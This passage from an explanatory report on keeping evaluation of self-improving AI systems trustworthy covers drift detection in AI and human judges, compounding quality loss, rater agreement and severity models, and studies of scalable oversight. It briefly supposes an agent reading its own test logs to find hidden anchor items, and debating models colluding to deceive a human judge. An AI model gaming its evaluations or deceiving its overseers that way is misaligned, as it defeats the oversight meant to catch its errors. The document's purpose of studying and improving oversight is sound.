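the alarm goes off after 39 checks. Real gaps vary, which slows the bet down. If they alternated between 0.2 and 0.6, starting with 0.2, the average would still be about 0.4 but the alarm would take 45 checks. Smaller changes take longer too. The June panel's drop of 0.8 points would lower the gap by only 0.04, and even with no scatter the alarm would take 95 checks.

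A stake of 2 would cut the number of checks from 39 to 21. But if the judge then gave full marks to an anchor that people had scored 0, the bet would lose all the money, and later bets could not win any back. Li's monitor sets each stake from the earlier gaps and caps it so that the money can't become negative.

### Two alarms and a waiting period

A separate monitor tracks the product's ordinary scores to detect a fall in quality. A stricter judge also lowers those scores, so both the system alarm and the anchor alarm may go off when only the judge has changed. Li's rule therefore adds a waiting period after the system alarm. If the anchor alarm has already gone off, or goes off during that period, the rule attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system. If only the anchor alarm goes off, the rule also attributes the change to the judge.

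Under the rule, a change in both the judge and the system is attributed to the judge alone because, Li argues, scores from a changed judge are no longer good evidence about the system. The developers would have to restore a trustworthy judge and then test the system again.

Li tested the method on two datasets of about 1,500 items each, one of replies from AI assistants and one of summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items.

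| | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms from the anchor bet | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms from repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

The judge change was a real switch from one Gemini model to another, which mostly gave slightly higher scores. Two of the 60 detections on assistant replies apparently came before the switch, because another of Li's tables gives the rate as 97%. This case is also little evidence about attribution, because the system alarm reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off.

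The stricter prompt, which told the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt, is a better test because it pushed scores down. In half of the 120 runs, the system had also got worse, and a verdict against the judge still counted as correct. The 110 correct verdicts on assistant replies required a waiting period of 300 items. When the waiting period was 50 items, the rule blamed the system in 29 runs instead of 10. For summaries, Li claims 240 correct verdicts out of 240 in the text, but the results table covers only 120 runs.

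Anchors must be frequent enough to detect a change in the judge before it is attributed to the system. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, the monitor detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on assistant replies. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores, this sparser set-up, with a waiting period of 50 items, wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs.

The z-tests show why an ordinary significance test doesn't suit continuous monitoring. Li calls repeated z-tests the industry default. After each new anchor score, the test checks whether recent gaps differ from the baseline at the 5% level. A single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but 27 independent tests would give at least one 75% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75$. Each of Li's streams allowed about 240 anchor checks. These tests overlapped, so they weren't independent, but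 there were far too many of them to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%.

Li tested only LLM judges, and people would be harder to monitor. If 48 of the 480 answers the health panel reads each week were anchors, the panel would complete 39 checks within a week and 95 in about two. But each of the ten reviewers would see only about five anchors a week, so finding the same two-point drop in one person would take around eight weeks. Monitoring only the whole panel would be faster, but it would miss one reviewer becoming stricter while another became more lenient.

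The limit on false alarms also assumes that an unchanged judge's expected gap is the same at every check. A tired reviewer might score a whole afternoon's anchors low and return to normal the next day. The monitor could flag this as a lasting change, so developers would need to spread each reviewer's anchors over many sessions and test the method on people before relying on the 5% limit.

### Small losses that add up

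Even with a perfectly steady judge, developers can miss a decline if they compare each version only with the one before it. They may reasonably accept a tiny loss of quality in exchange for a faster or cheaper system. Suppose the health system starts at 8.0 and the developers accept any version that scores no more than 0.1 below its predecessor. If every version uses the whole allowance, the score after 20 cycles is

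$$8.0 - 20 \times 0.1 = 6.0.$$

Each decision followed the rule, but the system has lost 2.0 points. If the developers had compared each version with the original and allowed the same loss of 0.1, the score could not have fallen below 7.9.

Comparison with the original is also easier. The number of answers reviewers need to read to detect a difference is roughly proportional to one over the square of that difference. A loss of 2.0 is 20 times as large as a loss of 0.1, so detecting it takes about 1/400 as many answers. The reviewers should score the original's saved answers again alongside the new ones, because comparing today's scores with the original's old scores would bring back any drift in the panel's scoring.

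Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. It can occur when the makers of each new drug only have to show that it is not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and reduced the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

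In one simulation, each update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates would lower both by 12.5. When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, the software ended up significantly worse than the original on both measures.

Comparing updates only with the original caused a different problem. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software was much better than the original, this policy approved versions that lost much of the gain, and it did about as badly as approving everything. Feng, Emerson and Simon controlled the creep in both simulations by requiring each update to be acceptable against every version approved so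 far, but this policy was more cautious. In the second simulation, comparing with only the last approved version gave the best average performance, because that policy used a looser statistical test and approved good updates more readily.

An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. *SAGE* (2026) compares two rules for accepting the changes that AI agents make to their own skills. With the model DeepSeek-V4 on the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, changes that passed the simpler rule made the agent fail 36.5% of the problems it could already solve. Changes that passed a stricter statistical rule caused no such failures, and the agent's final score was higher, at 48.78 compared with 34.15. The health developers could keep a list of questions that earlier versions answered safely and test each new version on them.

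A fixed baseline can't reveal losses that the evaluation never measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a system's true score can fall while its measured score rises at every accepted step. The proof uses an evaluation with a time limit. Suppose the first version solves five tasks within the limit and would solve four more with extra time, while a later version solves six within the limit and would solve no more with extra time. The measured score rises from 5 to 6, but the number of tasks the system can solve falls from 9 to 6. Comparing the two versions under the same limit would still show an improvement, but a longer limit would reveal the loss. For the health system, this is a reason to give reviewers an hour and full access to sources for a few answers from both versions, instead of the usual ten minutes.

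Gains can accumulate, as losses can. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if each accepted step has a demonstrated minimum gain, the total gain is at least the sum of those minimums, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. Twenty demonstrated gains of at least 0.1 points would therefore guarantee a total gain of at least 2 points. The chances of error also add up, so keeping the overall risk of error at 5% would mean allowing only 0.25% for each of the 20 steps. Judges would have to read a great deal to demonstrate such a small gain with so little risk of error.

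### How anchors fail

All these methods depend on something staying the same, and reviewers can undermine that by remembering it. A reviewer who recognises an anchor may repeat the old score to be consistent, which hides drift, or may guess that it is a test and read it with unusual care. The health developers could prepare several hundred anchors and rarely show a reviewer the same one twice. Rewording the answers would make them harder to recognise, but reviewers would then no longer be scoring the same items.

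Anchors can also leak into training. If developers train an automated judge on the anchors and their labels, it can keep scoring them correctly while its verdicts on everything else shift. If the anchors' questions reach the system's training data, the system may answer them well without having improved on others. Li's design keeps the anchors out of all other calibration. This is harder in a self-improvement loop, because an agent that can read its own test logs might find the anchors.

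Anchors may also stop resembling the work. Those from January contain none of the faults that a later version introduces, and Gong and colleagues warn that fixed references lose coverage as new kinds of failure appear. Even with representative anchors, a change that affects only one topic can go undetected. Suppose the panel becomes 0.8 points stricter, but only on answers about infants, which make up 5% of the anchors. The average anchor score falls by 0.04 points, and at a stake of 1 the bet would need more than 1,800 checks to raise the alarm, compared with 95 if the change affected every topic. Li accepts this weakness because separate bets for each topic would leave fewer anchors for each bet. The health developers might still run a separate bet for infants and drug doses, where a mistake does the most harm.

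The reference labels may become outdated. If the panel has become stricter because of new medical guidance, the anchor alarm will correctly signal a change, but adjusting the scores to January's standard would undo what the panel has learned. Li proposes relabeling the anchors from time to time against the current standard.

If developers replace all the anchors at once, they can't tell whether a jump in the gap comes from the judge or from the new items. Gong and colleagues recommend an overlap, in which the old and new references score some of the same material. The health developers could replace 20 of 200 anchors each month and have the panel score both the old 20 and their replacements that month.

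But replacing the anchors gradually can hide gradual drift. If the current panel labels each new batch and becomes slightly more lenient every month, the new labels will too, and the gap between the panel's ratings and the anchor labels will barely change. After ten months, no January labels would be left to compare against. Comparing each version only with its predecessor has the same problem. Developers can avoid it by permanently keeping a small core of the original anchors and asking doctors from outside the panel to label the new ones.

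## How can human evaluators be kept accurate and consistent?

Anchor items reveal a change in the panel only after it has affected some verdicts. Developers can reduce such changes by training and organising reviewers well, but first they need to measure how consistent the reviewers are.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two members of the health panel read the same 100 answers. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and they split on the other 8, with each rejecting 4 that the other accepts. They agree on 92% of the answers, which sounds excellent. But each of them accepts 94%, so even if they had picked their rejections at random, they would be expected to agree on

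$$0.94^2 + 0.06^2 \approx 0.887.$$

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because, of the ten answers that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only two.

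Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If the same reviewers had both accepted 46 answers, both rejected 46 and split on 8, their agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa can therefore fall as a self-improving system makes fewer serious errors, even if reviewers are just as careful, so developers should also look at the counts.

Weighted kappa allows for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for chance and works with any number of raters. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores from 1 to 7 that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries, mostly AI-written. When two raters scored the same summary, their scores for factual accuracy were identical 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. For coherence, it was 0.31.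 The raters gave so many 7s that much of their agreement could have happened by chance.

### Repeating one's own score

The intraclass correlation, which measured how well the Duke researchers repeated their own scores, has a similar weakness. It compares the error in a single score with the total spread of scores:

$$\text{ICC} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{error}^2}{\text{SD}^2}.$$

The Duke researchers' error was 1.59 points and their ICC was 0.59, which implies a standard deviation (SD) of about 2.5 points. If the ideas had been more alike and the SD had been 2.0, the same error would have given an ICC of only 0.37. The error in points therefore carries over more easily to another panel that uses a similar scale.

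A change in one person's score must reach about 4.4 points to count as real. When a developer averages $n$ independent changes, that threshold falls to $4.4/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a shift of half a point takes about 78 pairs of scores.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, researchers' ratings of the two most influential criteria, clarity and applicability, were among the least consistent between sessions. Weighted kappa was 0.28 for clarity and 0.42 for applicability, compared with 0.60 for originality. The health developers could measure the influence and consistency of each criterion, then start by rewriting any that are influential but rated inconsistently.

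### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can agree because they share a fault, such as marking too harshly. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, analyses a German examination in which 18 trained specialists marked 307 essays on a four-level scale. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both marked, and their weighted kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.67 tied for the highest of the 14 pairs compared. They were also the two harshest markers in the group.

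Rater 13 and the much more lenient Rater 03 agreed on only 5 of 21 essays. Rater 03 gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements, but the two ranked the essays fairly similarly. A supervisor who looked only at agreement would have trusted the first pair and worried about the second, even though the main difference was that both raters in the first pair were harsh.

A whole panel can go wrong in the same way. If all ten health reviewers gradually stop minding missing caveats, they can agree as often as before while their verdicts get worse. Pressure to agree may even cause this, because raters can reach agreement by attending to superficial features such as an answer's length, which is easier to agree on than whether the answer is true.

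Low agreement between raters can hide useful judgements. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams, four raters scored 148 submissions. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was close to zero. But their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams were better. The comparison between teams was still fair because every rater scored every submission, so the harsh raters lowered all the teams' averages equally.

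### Separating severity from quality

The health reviewers can't all read every answer, so their developers need another way to allow for severity. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers used to track examination markers, can do this. Its full form adds a term for the difficulty of each criterion:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that reviewer $j$ gives answer $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$. The answer's quality is $\theta_n$, the criterion's difficulty is $\delta_i$, the reviewer's severity is $\alpha_j$, and the difficulty of moving from a score of $k-1$ to $k$ is $\tau_k$. Software estimates all these terms together from the recorded scores.

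If reviewers only accept or reject, there is one step, and its difficulty can be counted as part of $\delta_i$. The probability of acceptance is then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j)}}.$$

For a borderline answer, the three terms cancel and the probability of acceptance is 50%. If the reviewer's severity rises by 0.5, that probability falls to 38%. For a good answer, the same rise lowers it only from 95% to 92%, so a change in severity matters most for borderline work.

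In the German examination, the harshest and most lenient raters were 4.64 units apart. If a rater halfway between them were equally likely to give an essay either of two adjacent levels, the lenient rater would choose the higher of the two 91% of the time and the harsh rater 9% of the time. Raw averages hid some of these differences. Raters 10 and 14 gave average levels of 3.48 and 3.45, on a scale numbered from 2 to 5, but Rater 10 had received weaker essays. Adjusted for the quality of the essays, their averages were 3.94 and 3.15.

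Correcting for rater severity can also affect which AI system ranks highest. In the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied, a model trained on human-written summaries ranked just above one trained on human feedback. Their order reversed in a related statistical model that had no term for severity, so the correction can't explain that reversal. The rankings shifted further in the many-facet model, which does include severity. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers had to fit each AI system's data separately after a combined model didn't work.

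### How much overlap do reviewers need?

If five reviewers read only answers about infants and the other five read only answers about drug doses, lower scores from the first group could mean harsher reviewers or worse answers. To tell which, both groups have to score some of the same answers.

*Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, a guide from the Rasch software maker Winsteps, describes three plans for having 12 judges score 96 essays by 32 students. If every judge scores every essay, there are 1,152 ratings. A plan with 180 ratings also works if chains of shared essays, students or judges connect everyone. Even one rating per essay, 96 in total, can be enough, because each student's three essays go to different judges. This last plan takes much less work but gives imprecise estimates. For robust estimates, the guide recommends at least 30 observations of each judge and of everything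 else in the model, and at least 10 of each score.

A few extra readings can link all the raters on a large panel. In the German examination, two people marked each essay, and one marker also scored two essays from each of the other 17 markers' piles. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend having all raters score the same linking set if most items get only one rating. This suits the health panel because its answers are separate, unlike the students' essays, which come in connected threes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having three to five people rate each answer, but that would cut the number of answers the panel can cover each week from 480 to between 96 and 160.

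Even with good overlap, the model measures each reviewer's severity relative to the others. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, so if all ten reviewers become harsher by the same amount, the estimated quality of the answers falls and no reviewer appears to have changed. To detect the shift, the health developers would need answers with fixed labels from outside the panel. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models also commonly treat each person's severity as constant during an assessment. The developers would have to estimate severity separately for each period or use a model in which it can change.

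The estimates can also show that a scale has too many levels. Each step up should be harder than the last, so $\tau_k$ should rise with $k$. If moving from 3 to 4 is easier than moving from 2 to 3, then 3 is never the most likely score for any answer, and merging it with a neighbouring score may be better. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) discusses a dataset of 50,070 social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. Its makers reduced the question about genocide from five possible responses to two because the steps didn't work properly for human raters. When nine language models answered the original questions, the steps for violence were also out of order, although the models agreed well, with an alpha of 0.758.

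### Agreement among recent expert panels

Correcting for evaluators' severity helps little when differences in severity matter little, as in one large medical evaluation. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of AI systems on health conversations. Its data include 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion, with two physicians judging the typical case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so kappa would be only about 0.37 if every case had two physicians.

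Correcting perfectly for differences in physicians' leniency would leave most of their disagreement in place, because those differences explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the case, on how a particular physician responded to it, or on chance. Seven physicians had unusual records, but removing their votes reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

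Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement. When the question was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This suggests that the health developers should make sure reviewers see the baby's age before judging an answer about fever, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

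A smaller evaluation reached better agreement on narrower questions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the evaluation company Forum AI had experts judge AI answers about the news. Senior practitioners helped to develop the standards, and two other experts then applied them independently to each of these tasks:

| Judgement | Krippendorff's alpha on the final test |
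|---|---|
| Type of source, from six categories | 0.83 |
| Whether the state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 |

The company's minimum was 0.67, so the last result fell just short. State control had scored 0.93 on an earlier set, but few sources in the final test were state-controlled, which made the estimate much less certain. Each task had two experts, so these figures can't show how well a larger group would agree. The company also has an interest in showing that its method works.

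When Forum AI's experts disagree, a senior expert settles the dispute, and if the same kind keeps recurring, the company revises the standard. If the disagreement is deeper but reasonable, a larger group discusses the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. HealthBench's data include each physician's vote, so other researchers can study the disagreements. A single settled label is easier to use, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that it hides ambiguity that may be meaningful.

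### Errors and differences in values

A majority vote can settle which label to use, but when reviewers disagree over values, it doesn't show that the minority made a factual mistake. If two health reviewers disagree about the right dose of paracetamol, they can look it up, and at least one of them is wrong. But they may agree on the facts about a child's fever and still disagree about when a parent should take the child to a doctor, because they weigh the risks differently.

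Suppose one reviewer thinks missing a serious infection is 100 times as bad as a needless visit. That reviewer should recommend a visit whenever the chance of serious infection is above $1/101$, or about 1%. Another reviewer thinks a missed infection is 20 times as bad, which puts the threshold at $1/21$, or about 5%. If both know that a child has a 3% chance of serious infection, the first should still recommend a visit and the second should not.

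Developers can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement by asking reviewers for the probability and the recommendation separately. Better evidence or training can help settle disputes about the probability. Someone with the authority to do so should settle disputes about the recommendation by setting a policy, rather than leaving them to the current panel. Otherwise, replacing two reviewers could turn a 6–4 vote into a 4–6 vote, and the developers might mistake the reversal for drift.

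### Practices that help reviewers

Written rubrics are a sensible place to start. Forum AI illustrates each of its neutrality rules with clear examples of answers that pass and fail, and revises rules that experts apply differently. Its experts reached an encouraging level of agreement, but they didn't also work without the standards, so we can't tell how much the rubric helped. In HealthBench, criteria that called for value judgements led to more disagreement, but the features of wording that Borgohain and Mariathas examined explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Better wording will probably settle some recurring disputes, but not remove all differences between reviewers.

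Training also has limits. The German markers were specialists with extensive training, yet their severity still differed widely. The Council of Europe guide cites research in which personal feedback also did not have a large effect. But most of the German markers applied their own standards predictably, and the Rasch model can correct for predictable harshness or leniency. Training may therefore be more useful for making each reviewer consistent than for making all reviewers equally strict. Large testing companies may do better, since Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects among the companies' experienced markers, but they note that AI developers often rely on smaller, temporary groups of raters.

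Developers can use items with known answers to find reviewers who need help. Forum AI gives candidates pre-scored and ambiguous cases before they join a panel, and developers can also mix known-answer items into reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose a good reviewer judges 90% of these items correctly and a weak one 70%. If developers investigate anyone who gets 15 or fewer right out of 20, they will investigate the weak reviewer about 76% of the time and the good one about 4% of the time. With only five items, they would struggle to tell the two apart.

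Mixing in faulty answers may also help keep reviewers' standards steady as the system improves. In the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues, people's judgements changed when blue dots became rare but hardly changed when the share of blue dots stayed the same. Nobody has shown that adding faulty answers has this effect on people who evaluate AI. The faulty answers would also have to look realistic.

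Double marking, in which two reviewers judge the same answer independently, catches more faults per answer but fewer per hour. If each reviewer recognises 70% of faulty answers and their misses are independent, at least one of them will recognise 91%. But the ten reviewers can read either 480 answers once or 240 answers twice. Single marking would catch as many faulty answers as perfect reviewers would find in 336 answers, whereas double marking would catch only as many as they would find in 218, even if every dispute were settled correctly. Double marking is worth the extra time for measuring agreement and for decisions in which a single mistake would be serious.

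When two reviewers disagree, developers can average their scores or ask a more experienced reviewer to decide. But if both make the same mistake, such as missing a dangerous omission, they may agree on the score, and the answer won't be sent to the experienced reviewer. That reviewer should therefore also read a few answers on which the first two agreed.

When the rubric changes, as it will if reviewers discover new criteria while grading, the answers it affects need regrading. Suppose the panel adds a rule about infants, and 100 of the 2,000 graded answers concern infants. Regrading those 100 takes about 17 hours, and the other 1,900 grades can stay the same. The old grades should stay on record beside the new ones.

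There is less evidence about rotation and workload limits. One argument for rotating pairs regularly is that it makes it harder for partners to consult each other, or for one to imitate the other to avoid a penalty for disagreeing. Rotation also connects the whole panel. DeMars and colleagues found that sharing work with many partners made the Rasch estimates only slightly less precise than sharing more work with two.

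The Council of Europe guide lists workload as a possible influence on severity but notes that little research explains why some markers are harsher than others. The health developers could find a workload limit for their own panel by comparing scores on known-answer items from early and late in each session.

### Asking which answer is better

Comparative verdicts avoid some of these problems, since a reviewer's overall severity largely cancels out. The usual way to turn such verdicts into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, groups with the Elo system for rating chess players. Each version of the AI system has a strength $\beta$, and the probability that a reviewer prefers version A to version B is

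$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}}.$$

If a harsh reviewer subtracts the same amount from both strengths, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the probability stays the same.

Suppose reviewers prefer the health system's June version to its January version in 60 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so June's score is higher by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If September beats June by the same margin, the model predicts that September will beat January with odds of $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to 1, or about 69% of the time. The developers can test this by having reviewers compare September with January directly. A very different result would suggest that a single score per version is too simple, perhaps because reviewers care about different qualities in different pairs.

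The model can't show whether any version is good enough. Adding 5 to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural point at which an answer becomes acceptable. If January's version leaves out the urgent-care warning in 30 of 100 answers about young babies and June's leaves it out in 20, reviewers may rightly prefer June's, even though both versions are still dangerous.

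One remedy is to include reference answers that doctors outside the panel have judged barely acceptable, then measure how often the panel prefers the new version's answers to them. But those doctors still have to judge the reference answers on an absolute scale, and the panel still has to check for individual dangerous answers that an average preference can hide. Comparisons also take longer because the panel must read two answers. If each answer takes ten minutes to read, the panel can make only 240 comparisons a week, and a 60% preference for the new version would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

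### A schedule for the panel of ten

The ten reviewers each have time for 48 ten-minute readings a week. One way to divide them is:

| Work | Slots per reviewer | Slots for the panel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five known-answer items that everyone scores | 5 | 50 | Compare reviewers' accuracy and severity |
| Old anchor items, different for each reviewer | 5 | 50 | Detect a change in the whole panel |
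| New answers that two people mark | 4 | 40 | Measure agreement |
| Settling disputes and checking some agreed verdicts | 2 | 20 | Correct labels and find unclear rules |
| New answers that one person marks | 32 | 320 | Find faults |
| Total | 48 | 480 | |

The panel reads 340 different new answers, 140 fewer than if it did no checking. It can still take 266 of them from the high-risk group, which covers infants and drug doses. At the error rates assumed earlier, reading those 266 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one serious error. The remaining 74 can be a random sample. Each side-by-side comparison with the previous version would take two slots from this reading.

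Each week the reviewers form five pairs, and both members of a pair independently mark the same four answers. Partners change every week, so after nine weeks everyone will have worked with everyone else and the panel will have 180 double-marked answers. That is slightly more than Forum AI used to test agreement on neutrality. The margin of error on that result was about 0.12 in either direction, so the developers shouldn't react to a small change in kappa.

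After four weeks, each reviewer has scored 20 known-answer items, enough for the accuracy check. The developers can then estimate each reviewer's severity and spend an hour training the panel on the cases that caused the most trouble. This hour replaces six single readings per reviewer. Every three months, the developers can revise the rubric, regrade the saved answers affected by the changes, and have doctors outside the panel label new known-answer items. If reviewers leave, it is best to replace at most two at a time, so that at least eight remain to link the old panel's scores to the new panel's.

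## How much of the judging can be handed to AI?

Even a well-organised panel of ten reads only 340 new answers a week, while the health-question system might write 100,000. AI can narrow this gap by helping reviewers judge each answer or by giving the verdicts itself. The main risk of helping reviewers is that the help misleads them. When AI gives the verdicts, nobody reads most of the answers, so its mistakes can spread through the loop unnoticed.

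### Critics, debates and claim checkers

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they can't fully check unaided. In one such method, critique, a second model reads an answer and lists possible faults for the reviewer to check. A reviewer who wouldn't have thought to ask about the baby's age can quickly confirm that an answer ignores it once the critique points this out. The private warnings about a manipulative adviser in *LLM Wardens* were a kind of critique.

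Reviewers can also use a critic to choose which answers to read. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are seriously wrong, and the critic flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers can then read about a tenth of the answers and still see 8 of the 10 wrong ones. But the critic also flags 999 sound answers, so only about one flag in 126 is correct, and reviewers who meet that many false alarms may start dismissing the flags. They also never see the two wrong answers that the critic missed.

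In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. One model might say that a six-week-old baby with a fever can stay at home, and the other might reply that the advice it cites is for older children. The judge then only has to check that point. The method rests on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. It fails if the judge can't follow the rebuttal or if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge.

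Claim checkers, described earlier, save the reviewer a search but can't reveal what an answer left out.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts, while Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Si and colleagues (2024) found that language models help people check whether claims are true, except when the models are convincingly wrong. That exception matters most in a self-improvement loop, because selecting for human approval can favour convincing errors.

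### Two large tests of people working with AI

People and AI could judge better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Researchers call this human-AI complementarity. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,886 questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, with more than 420 people recruited online. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the participants was right 49.9% of the time.

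The researchers then combined human and AI answers, using the human one when the AI's confidence was low. The best such rule reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of about four questions in 952, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

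Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. Most of the overall gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.

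In the second kind of help, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions. Accuracy on deception didn't change, because the AI split up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. The test set had 122 questions from eight sources, so the result for any one source is very uncertain.

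A larger study found more room for people to contribute. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different questions:

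| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time. The researchers chose tasks that a screening model got wrong at least 30% of the time, so the potential gain from choosing correctly between the two is probably smaller in ordinary work.

They tried to realise this gain with two kinds of help similar to those in the earlier study. One showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, and the other used Google's Gemini to split up the question:

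| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Change where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy does not show how seeing an AI's answers makes people worse at correcting its mistakes. In 1,000 questions, Sonnet makes about 347 mistakes. People working alone would correct about 127 of them, but people who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers would correct only about 71. People helped by Gemini were more accurate overall than people working alone, but they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

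When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

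Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. They also used each method with only one AI model, so a different pairing might have done better. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about fairness. But the candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of factual questions for which the assistant had no search engine.

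Choosing between the finished human and AI answers didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the selection rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, it scored on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

These raters were members of the public. Doctors might override an AI's medical mistakes more often, but neither study tested that. The studies do show that developers should measure how many AI errors reviewers correct, as well as the reviewers' overall accuracy. When the AI is mostly right, a panel that agrees with it more often can have higher overall accuracy but miss the errors it was needed to catch.

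### Evidence without a verdict

The kind of help AI gives may matter more than the amount. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues (cited by Shi and colleagues), people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. For the health panel, the AI would show a reviewer the current guidance on fever in infants, with the relevant sentence marked, and the reviewer would compare it with the answer.

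Developers can also record the reviewer's own verdict before showing the AI's. If the two differ, the reviewer can look again. Keeping both verdicts lets developers count how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this order, but their experiments didn't include it.

A second look also takes time. If it takes five minutes and the AI disagrees with the reviewer on a fifth of the answers, each answer takes eleven minutes on average instead of ten. The panel would then read about 436 answers a week instead of 480, which is worthwhile if the share of faults it recognises rises from 70% to more than about 77%.

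### When the system is stronger than its overseer

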